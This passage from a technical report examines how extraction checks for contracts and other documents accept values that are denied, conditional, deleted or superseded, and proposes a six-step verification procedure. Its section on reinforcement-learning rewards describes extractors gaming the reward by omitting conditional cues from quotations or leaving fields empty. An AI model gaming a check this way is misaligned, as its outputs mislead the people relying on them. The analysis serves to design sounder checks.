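One way to handle amendments is to write out the agreement as it reads after all the changes. Narendra and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase used GPT-4 for this. They first divided the documents into small sections, because they found that GPT-4 needed very specific context to amend a contract accurately. The model then listed the changes in each amendment, giving the number and title of the section to change and the exact new text. Next, it looked at pieces of the original agreement and decided whether each was the right place for a change. Finally, it produced the amended agreement without comments.

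The approach simplifies later steps because an extractor reads one text with one fee, and a support check no longer has to choose between clauses. But the list of changes has no field for an effective date. If the program copied only "the fee is €2,600 a month" into clause 4 of the example, the merged agreement would be wrong until January 2027. Even a correct merge is valid only for a particular date, so a company that needs the fee on three dates may need three merged texts.

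The list is also imprecise about location. In the prompt's example, an amendment replaces only the first paragraph of Section 2.2, but the output records the section and the new text without specifying the paragraph. A later step could delete the whole section by mistake.

A merged text also creates a problem for grounding checks, because a source span from it quotes a document that a model wrote and nobody signed. If the model made a mistake in the merge, a presence check against the merged text would confirm it. A program should therefore record which signed document each passage came from and compare the final value with that document. A restated agreement doesn't have this weakness, because the parties have signed the merged text.

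Narendra and colleagues did not measure how accurate the merging was, and only five of their 25 contracts had amendments. Their reported accuracy of 96.46% is for a later step, in which GPT-4 compared the contracts with the bank's standard templates. The people who judged its answers had experience with legal documents but were not lawyers. The paper's description of the method is useful, but the method still needs to be tested on contracts whose correct merged text is known.

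### Validity dates for each clause

The other approach keeps every version of a clause and records when it applies. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, use it in a contract language called DACL. A language model translates the contract once into a set of formal rules, a legal engineer reviews them, and ordinary software then applies them to each invoice or delivery. When the parties amend a clause, the model translates only that clause again. In DACL's terms, the fee example would have three versions:

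| Fee | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 1 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 |
| €2,300 | 1 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| €2,600 | 1 January 2027 | No end date |

The software receives a date and selects the version that covers it. DACL also requires that the versions of a clause have no gaps between them, that no two cover the same day, and that only the last may lack an end date.

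These rules catch some extraction errors without anyone rereading the contract. If the extractor had misread the start of the second version as 1 July, June would have no fee and the software would report a gap. If the extractor had left the first version's end date empty, that version would overlap with the others.

But the rules test only whether the dates fit together. Suppose the extractor missed the first amendment and recorded €2,000 as valid until 31 December 2026. The dates of the two remaining versions would still fit together, but every invoice from June to December would be €300 too low. A developer also needs a list of all signed amendments to compare with the versions in the record.

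The ban on gaps can also be too strict. Some contracts set a price for one year and leave the next year's price to later negotiations. A program could satisfy the rule without inventing a price by storing a version with the value "not agreed" for that period.

A validity date is also hard to assign when an amendment takes effect only after an event, such as a lender's consent, because the document gives a condition instead of a date. Until someone confirms that the event has happened, the old version should stay open and the new one should stay in a separate list.

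Sójka and Kowalczyk tested DACL on four real agreements with 100 invented events for each. Lawyers and other experts interpreted the contracts, and a separate program calculated the right answers. For comparison, general models received the full contract and the facts of each event. One agreement was a municipal contract with fees that change over time, and another was a transport contract with 76 different branches and price brackets:

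| Agreement | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | DACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal, dated fees | 36% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| Transport | 22% | 46% | 45% | 30% | 98% |
| All four | 58.0% | 82.8% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 99.5% |

The municipal contract is the closest to the fee example. GPT-5.2 got most of the contract's cases wrong when it had to answer immediately, but only one in twenty when it could reason first. Models can evidently choose a fee by date if they work through it, and newer models may do better still. The transport contract was much harder for them. Across all four agreements, 71% of the general models' errors involved a wrong variable, such as the rate for the wrong weight class, and hardly any were arithmetic mistakes.

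DACL's advantage comes partly from the experts who reviewed its formal rules before the test. If they miss a mistake, the software will repeat it on every invoice. Sójka and Kowalczyk work for the company that built DACL, which says it uses the system for more than 150 agreements. They acknowledge that their invented events under-represent rare sequences of several amendments. The test supports storing dates with clauses, but it doesn't show how reliably a model can work out those dates from a series of amendments.

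If the parties to the transport contract amend its rates, the carrier charges the rate in force when it issues the bill of lading, which records the goods it has received for shipment. For example, if a new rate starts on 1 January, the carrier issues the bill on 30 December, and the goods arrive on 3 January, the old rate applies. A program that looked up the rate by delivery date would find a real rate with correct validity dates but calculate the wrong charge.

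Another sample clause from the same contract sets the diesel surcharge percentage by the date of service. A single shipment may therefore need two dates, one for the rate and one for the surcharge. The record for each price should include the kind of date that governs it and the period in which it applies.

### Struck text and drafts

All these methods depend on the program receiving the words that are actually in force, and this can go wrong before any model processes the contract. Lawyers often show changes by striking out old words and underlining new ones. In the United States, an amendment to a credit agreement sometimes attaches a marked copy of the whole agreement and provides that the struck words are deleted and the underlined words are added, which makes the formatting part of the legal meaning.

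A converter that keeps all the words but drops the formatting can damage such a text in several ways:

| Marked text | Plain text |
|---|---|
| The interest margin is ~~2.25%~~ 2.75%. | The interest margin is 2.25% 2.75%. |
| The Borrower may ~~not~~ repay the loan early. | The Borrower may not repay the loan early. |
| The fee is €4,~~0~~500 a month. | The fee is €4,0500 a month. |

The first line has the same problem as the struck €4,000 in the service agreement, but a careful reader might suspect a deletion because two percentages in a row make no sense. The plain text of the second line is a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, so a support check would pass the wrong answer and reject the right one. In the third line, somebody changed €4,000 to €4,500 by replacing a single digit. The conversion produces a number that was never in any version, and a presence check for "€4,500" would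 reject the correct fee.

How well a program can detect deleted text depends on the file format. Word stores tracked deletions separately from ordinary text, so a converter can leave them out or label them. A web page usually marks struck words with a tag or style that a converter can read. In a PDF, the strikethrough may be just a drawn line with no connection to the letters, so the program has to compare their positions on the page. A plain-text file doesn't store strikethrough.

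Nobody appears to have measured how often struck text causes extraction errors. Koreeda and Manning converted all their contracts to plain text, including 375 PDFs, and checked the results by hand for conversion mistakes, but they don't discuss struck text. ISDA's study excluded PDF conversion. Narendra and colleagues had to abandon their first text-recognition program because it made too many errors on scanned contracts, and Sójka and Kowalczyk worked from machine-read text. None of these studies reports separate results for documents with marked changes, so their accuracy figures may not apply to such documents.

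A simple precaution is to have the converter label deletions in the text, for example as "[deleted: 2.25%] 2.75%". The extractor then receives both figures and their status, and a grounding check can reject any value that occurs only inside a deletion. The program can also search the converted text for phrases such as "stricken text" or "double-underlined text". Marked credit agreements often use these phrases to explain their formatting, and the explanation remains even if conversion removes the formatting. If the phrases appear without any deletion labels, the program should go back to the original file.

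Deleting the struck words automatically is riskier, because the same markings mean different things in different documents. A struck fee in a signed amendment is no longer in force, but in a draft that one side has sent to the other, it may be the only fee both sides have accepted, and the underlined figure beside it is an offer. A program that deleted the struck fee in the draft and kept the underlined one would record the offer as a contract term.

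An unmarked draft is easy to mistake for a contract. It may state a fee without any condition, in the same words as the final agreement, and because the draft never took effect, no later document has to withdraw it. A contract database should therefore record whether each document is signed, and fill fields such as "fee in force" only from signed documents. Drafts can still fill other fields, such as "fee first proposed by the supplier".

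## What the cases share and a check built from them

In all six cases, including the unsigned draft and the denied symptom, a program can copy a value accurately from the source and still record something false. A presence check passes the value because the words that make it wrong are outside the copied text. The cases differ in where those words are and how much work it takes to find them.

### Six cases in one table

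The last two columns describe the main check or method in each case.

| Case | What hides the assertion | Text needed | Precedence rule | Cost | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee decisions | A quotation that drops the "not" or stops before it | The sentence, sometimes the paragraph | The tribunal's findings over the claimant's account | One small classifier call per value | Any cue outside the quotation |
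| Single findings in clinical notes | Cues such as "denies", "return if" and "mother had" | Usually the sentence | None within a sentence; across notes, the newer result | Very little for rules; labelled examples for a classifier | Unlisted or distant cues, rare classes |
| Whole clinical notes | A templated denial that contradicts the history | The whole note | The history over the checklist | One verification per finding, plus corrections | Symptoms that later resolve, unlisted synonyms |
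| News articles | A reporting verb, or a denial in another sentence | The sentence for the speaker, the article for the event | Set for each field, such as participants over the media | One reading of the article | About a quarter of articles with conflicting mentions |
| Long records | Nothing: each old entry is a plain statement | Every entry about the same thing | The latest entry | A script for fixed formats, a model for prose | Entries that use a different name |
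| Contracts | An exception, an amendment or a lost strikethrough | The contract and all its amendments | The signed version in force on the date in question | A search per field and expert review of the rules | Amendments missing from the file |

The cases differ mainly in whether the extraction missed a cue or a replacement. A cue is often in the same sentence as the value, so a slightly longer quotation will usually recover it. A replacement, such as an amendment to a renewal date, can be anywhere in the file, and nothing in the old statement shows that it exists, so no fixed amount of extra context is sure to include it.

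The division isn't perfect, because an exception can be many pages from its rule and a journalist may report a denial one sentence after the rumour. But it is a good guide to how much reading a check requires. For a contract of 50,000 words and a schema with 40 fields, reading one 30-word sentence for each value means reading 1,200 words, while reading the whole contract for each field means 2 million. A search that returned ten 100-word passages per field would reduce the 2 million to 40,000, provided it found the right passages.

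Short documents avoid this trade-off. Hooman and colleagues' median extraction prompt was 3,552 tokens long, so rereading a much shorter note to check a finding adds relatively few tokens.

A replacement is also harder to rule out than a denial. A single "not" is enough to establish a denial, but no one can confirm from a contract file that the parties signed no further amendment.

### A procedure in six steps

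This procedure starts with the sentence, because that is cheap, and then searches for replacements:

1. Locate the value in the original document, keeping any labels for deleted text. An answer such as "no" may not occur as a word, so locate its quoted passage instead.
2. Widen the source span to the complete sentence, then to its section and heading. A program should do this, so that the model that chose the quotation doesn't also choose its boundaries.
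3. Label the assertion status and the speaker. A model reads the widened span and picks from a fixed list, which includes "attributed to someone else" and "unclear".
4. Search the document for competing mentions. Search for the field and its synonyms, not for the extracted value, and keep the extractor's answer out of the prompt. Label each mention as in step 3 and record its date.
5. Apply the precedence rule for this type of document and this field. A script can do this once the mentions have dates, sections and speakers.
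6. Return "accept", "reject" or "unresolved", with the passages that decided the matter.

"Unresolved" is for values whose status is unclear, conflicts that no rule covers, and conditions that depend on facts outside the file. Unresolved items should be checked by a person or against another document, not left as empty fields.

How often a value occurs does not show whether it is current, so frequency cannot replace the rule in step 5. *ODKE+* (Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Apple that extracts facts from web pages, mainly Wikipedia. A second language model judges whether the text supports each fact, which reduced hallucinated extractions by 35%. The system then ranks competing values partly by how often they occur in the sources, but an old job title may occur in far more places than its replacement.

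The record should also store when a fact holds separately from when it entered the database, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *5W1H+Which*. Suppose an amendment lowers a fee from 1 October but reaches the database in November. The lower fee applied in October, but anyone who consulted the database that month would have found the higher one. An auditor may need both figures. The proposal also keeps negations and conditions attached to each claim, but its designers have not yet run any experiments.

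Nobody has tested the six steps together. VERGE comes closest, but its counterpart to step 4, the search for missed evidence, did not raise recall.

### The procedure applied to the service agreement

These are the results for the five wrong values in the invented service agreement and the three right ones, assuming that the converter labelled the struck figure as deleted:

| Value | Status after widening | Competing passage | Result |
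|---|---|---|---|
| Fee: €5,000 | Denied in clause 3 | Clause 1 | Reject |
| Fee: €6,200 | Hypothetical, because it needs an order | Clause 1 | Reject |
| Fee: €3,900 | Attributed to a sales agent | Clause 1 | Reject |
| Fee: €4,000 | Deleted in clause 1 | The figure beside it | Reject |
| Fee: €4,500 | Affirmed in clause 1 | None that the parties affirm for this case | Accept |
| Renewal date: 1 March 2026 | Affirmed in clause 5 | The amendment | Reject |
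| Renewal date: 1 June 2026 | Affirmed in the amendment | Clause 5, which the amendment overrides | Accept |
| Automatic renewal: no | Clause 6 denies renewal | None | Accept |

Step 3 is enough to reject four of the wrong values. Only the old renewal date needs steps 4 and 5.

Rejecting €6,200 depends on the field's rule that a conditional fee counts only if the file shows that the condition has been met. If someone later adds an order for weekend support to the file, the program should reconsider the fee.

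If the converter lost the strikethrough on €4,000, clause 1 contains two affirmed fees and no rule for choosing between them. Both €4,000 and the correct €4,500 are unresolved, and a person has to open the original. If the amendment is missing from the file, the result is worse, because the program accepts 1 March 2026 without alerting anyone.

### Occurrence and entailment in BatteryLake

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) sets a requirement that covers much of steps 1 to 3. Its system collects facts about battery experiments, such as a cell's chemistry and capacity, from dataset web pages and scientific papers. When the system returns a value, it must quote evidence that occurs in the source and entails that value. Otherwise, it must answer that the source doesn't state the value.

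If fully enforced, this constraint would reject the €5,000 fee, because clause 3 does not entail it. But Zhu and colleagues describe only one automatic test of evidence, a string match for the quotation. If a dataset page stated that its cells "are not LFP" (lithium iron phosphate), a model could return LFP as the chemistry, quote the sentence exactly and pass. Enforcing entailment therefore depends on the model following its instructions and on human reviewers noticing when it hasn't.

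The constraint would still accept the old renewal date, as would any entailment test on a single passage. BatteryLake has a partial rule for precedence between sources. Its program uses the dataset's own page first and consults the paper only for fields that the page left empty or supported with low confidence. If the page supports an outdated capacity with high confidence and the paper corrects it, the program never compares the two.

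Zhu and colleagues write that reviewers see both values whenever sources conflict, but in their published algorithm, the paper's value replaces the page's value without a conflict flag if the paper's value has the higher confidence score. Confidence is a poor basis for that choice, because a model can assign high confidence to its reading of a superseded value.

Some designs require only that a quoted passage appear in the source. *Warranted Extraction* (Rosing, 2026) describes a verifier for rules about which treatments a health insurer covers. It matches each extracted claim to a verbatim passage in a fixed copy of the insurer's policy, which lets anyone confirm later which version the passage came from. But insurers' policies also list treatments they do not cover, and a program can quote an exclusion as exactly as it can quote a coverage rule.

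### Label proximity in HALO

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called HALO that also tests where the value appears. In the paper's example, an extracted amount gets 0.30 for an exact match in the document, 0.40 for appearing next to the expected label, 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for falling in a plausible range. A total with two digits swapped scores about 0.30 because it fails both the match and label tests.

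Label proximity can catch a number copied into the wrong field, such as a threshold returned as a minimum transfer amount. It does not help with the service agreement. Each of the four wrong fees occurs exactly, follows the word "fee", has a valid format and is plausible, so each scores

0.30 + 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.00

The correct fee may even score lower than the struck-out one. If the converter lost the strikethrough, the text reads "a fee of €4,000 €4,500 a month". A label search that took only the first figure after "fee" would give 0.40 to €4,000 and nothing to €4,500, leaving €4,500 with a total of 0.60.

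HALO also tests whether numbers are consistent, for example whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. An invoice the supplier has since withdrawn still passes this test if its lines add up.

Răduță and colleagues argue that several layers are safer than one because an error has to get past all of them. If three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, all three together miss only 0.1%. But exact matching, fuzzy matching and label proximity all accept a superseded value for the same reason, so the third check catches almost none of these errors that the first misses.

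HALO also includes a language-model judge, which is a more promising defence. On 2,700 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written texts in which people marked the hallucinations, the matching rules had an AUC of 0.640, compared with 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging either judge's score with the rules' score slightly lowered the judge's AUC. The test measured neither label proximity nor performance on superseded values. The six-step procedure doesn't average scores, because a value that the source denies should be rejected however well the number matches.

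### Three current values and five old ones

Developers can also use a check to train an extractor. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several answers to the same question. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the usual formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

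advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model reads the service agreement eight times and returns the current renewal date three times and the old one five times. A presence check gives every answer a reward of 1. A check that rejects superseded values gives 1 to the current date and 0 to the old one, so the rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.

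| Answer | Number | Reward, presence check | Advantage | Reward, full check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 (current) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 March 2026 (superseded) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |

When the rewards are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. *FinixDoc* (2026), which applies GRPO to financial documents, adds a small constant to the denominator, so the result is zero. The presence check therefore does not train the model to choose the current date.

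The presence check can also do harm. If one of the five old dates were invented, the check would give seven rewards of 1 and one of 0. The invented date would have an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven answers would each have +0.38. Training would then make the four remaining old dates more likely, along with the three current ones.

The full check also gives no training signal if all eight answers are wrong. A model that returned the current value 5% of the time would get all eight wrong in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸). Training should therefore start with documents that the model sometimes gets right, such as contracts with a single amendment.

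Using the full check to reward every answer need not take much computation. Step 4 doesn't use the extracted value, so the program can search each document once per field and reuse the results for all eight answers.

### Rewards for leaving out the cue

The model can also raise its reward by choosing what to quote. Suppose all eight answers return €6,200, but four quote all of clause 2 and four quote only "the fee is €6,200 a month". If the reward depends on whether the quotation entails the value, the complete quotations get 0 and the shortened ones get 1. Their advantages are −1 and +1, so the model learns to omit the "if", even without any intention to deceive.

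A small bonus for short quotations would make this worse. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence* warns that GRPO can magnify minor differences in reward. If eight answers get the same reward, except that one gets an extra 0.01 for brevity, that answer's advantage is +2.65, the same as if the bonus had been 1.

The remedy is step 2, in which the program sets the boundaries of the text. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) uses a similar approach to train a model that answers questions about long documents. A search program retrieves the paragraph, table or figure that best matches each quotation. A judge model then scores an image of the retrieved block, not the quotation, so it can still see an "if" at the start of the paragraph.

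The judge also receives the correct answer. It scores the model's answer (*a*), the relevance of the evidence (*r*) and its coverage (*c*) from 0 to 5, and the reward is

reward = (*a* / 5) × ((*r* + *c*) / 10)

A wrong answer with *a* = 0 scores 0 however good the evidence looks, so an old renewal date would score 0 even with a perfect quotation from clause 5. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that search the web, adding a reward for cited evidence only when the final answer is correct.

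As a side effect of the training, the model's citations per answer rose from 2.1 to 4.6, while their precision fell from 37.6% to 26.5%. The model found more of the required evidence, but that advantage disappeared when Liu, Zhang and Xiao limited it to its earlier number of citations. A separate judge considered the extra evidence mostly relevant, so the increase was not pure gaming. But if a check accepts a value when any one span supports it, as LangStruct's function does, each extra quotation gives the value another chance to pass. A developer could limit the number of quotations or penalise irrelevant ones.

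Their search program always returns a block, even for a quotation that the model invented. An extractor should not copy this weakness, so a reward for field extraction should first require the quotation to occur in the document.

### Rewards for leaving the field empty

An over-strict check causes the opposite problem. Suppose a developer gives +1 for an accepted value, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for an empty field. With a perfect check, an extractor that is right 90% of the time averages 0.8 per value. If the check wrongly rejects half of the correct values, only 45% pass and the average falls to 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10. The extractor would then score higher by leaving every field empty. A filter that rejected every sentence containing "not" could have this effect on clinical notes.

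Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, had to set this balance when they used GRPO to train models on receipts. Their collection contains 10,656 images with up to 19 fields each, many of them legitimately empty. The reward for each field depends on both the model's answer and the reference:

| Reference | Model returns a value | Model returns nothing |
|---|---|---|
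| Contains a value | 0 to 1, depending on the match | 0 |
| Empty | −0.5 | +0.3 |

They kept the reward for a correct empty field low because a higher one could teach the model to leave everything empty. The numbers imply a threshold for answering. Suppose a model has found one candidate, and *q* is the probability that it is right. If it is wrong, the field should be empty. Returning the candidate pays better on average if

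*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) > 0.3(1 − *q*)

which means *q* must exceed about 0.44.

This reward can penalize a denied value but not a superseded one. If clause 3 were the only clause about the fee, the reference would be empty and an answer of €5,000 would lose 0.5. The old renewal date would bring no penalty, because the reference contains another date and both a wrong date and an empty field score 0. A model that can't decide between two dates should therefore always guess. To discourage this, a developer could subtract points for a superseded value and give no penalty for "unresolved".

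After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 0.774 to 0.795, while the F1 of a 2-billion-parameter model from another family fell from 0.650 to 0.447. In a separate error analysis, the trained 4-billion-parameter model missed 849 values and invented 248, while Gemini 3 Pro invented 516. That analysis doesn't include the 4-billion-parameter model before GRPO, so it can't show whether the reward caused the omissions.

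One safeguard is to reward an empty field only when the model gives a reason that a program can check. *5W1H+Which* distinguishes information the source doesn't state from information that doesn't apply, hasn't been extracted yet or isn't something the user has permission to see. If the reason is "not stated", step 4 can test it by searching for the field.

### Published training on extraction

Researchers have only recently begun to use reinforcement learning for extraction. *EAGER* (2026), which trains models to extract events and the text spans that describe them, calls this use "largely unexplored". *Extract-0* (2025) reports that a document extractor's mean reward rose from 0.488 to a peak of 0.661 during training. An overall reward like this can't show whether the model got better at recognising denials or only at copying names.

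Some rewards also score the evidence. *GenProve* (2026) compares a model's cited sentences with reference citations and computes an F1, so irrelevant citations lower the reward. Its labels for how the text uses a source ("quotation", "compression" and "inference") don't record whether the source affirms or denies the statement. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) scores each reasoning step against reference evidence, which could in principle penalise a step that used an old clause.

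Nobody appears to have published a study that trains an extractor with such rewards and reports separate results for denied, conditional, attributed and superseded values. The reward in *Supersede* trained agents to maintain their own memory, not to fill in fields from a document. It is therefore unknown how much a full check would improve an extractor, or which new ways of gaming the check would appear.

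Until somebody runs that experiment, reference values are the safer reward where they exist, provided the people who wrote them followed the precedence rule. The source check can then score only the evidence. Where there are no reference values, the model learns the check's mistakes, so a developer should measure those mistakes before training.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts with a single difference that changes the right answer. For a grounding check, both texts should contain the same value, and the check should accept it in only one. A presence check returns the same result for both, so it gets half of the texts right but never both texts in a pair.

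The acceptable text should also contain a cue or an amendment that does not affect the value. Otherwise, a check could score well by rejecting every text with "not" in it. These invented pairs assume that the document contains nothing else about the fee or the renewal date:

| Kind | The check should accept the value | The check should reject the value |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The standard fee of €5,000 a month applies and does not include tax. | The standard fee of €5,000 a month does not apply. |
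| Condition | The fee is €6,200 a month. If the Customer pays late, interest is due. | If the Customer orders weekend support, the fee is €6,200 a month. |
| Attribution | As the sales agent said, the parties agree on a fee of €3,900 a month. | The sales agent said that the fee was €3,900 a month. |
| Deletion | The fee is €4,000 a month ~~plus expenses~~. | The fee is ~~€4,000~~ €4,500 a month. |
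| Replacement | The renewal date is 1 March 2026. *Amendment:* The notice period is now 60 days. | The renewal date is 1 March 2026. *Amendment:* The renewal date is now 1 June 2026. |

The pairs should also vary the distance between a value and the amendment that changes it. The same amendment could appear in the next sentence, 40 pages later or in a separate file. Some pairs should have one old value and others ten, because models often handle a few revisions well but fail on many.

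Two people should check every pair, since readers can disagree about whether an edit changes the answer. For contracts with planted contradictions, Roy Choudhury and colleagues say a reviewer must confirm that the edited clause conflicts with specific text elsewhere and that both clauses could not be true or in force together. By that standard, an amendment to the weekend fee does not replace the ordinary fee.

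For each kind of pair and each distance, a developer should report four rates:

- False acceptances: the share of unsupported values that the check accepts.
- False rejections: the share of supported values that it rejects.
- Unresolved results, counted separately for supported and unsupported values.
- Complete pairs: the share in which it gets both texts right.

Each kind also needs enough pairs. If a check makes no false acceptances in 100 pairs, its true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 pairs without an error.

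Half the values in such a test are wrong by design, so the results don't directly predict how a check will perform in use. Suppose a check accepts 10% of superseded values and rejects 5% of correct ones. If 20 of every 1,000 extracted values are superseded and the rest are correct, it will catch 18 of the 20 but also reject 49 correct values, so only 27% of its rejections will be justified. A developer also needs a random sample of real documents to estimate how many correct values the check will send back for review.
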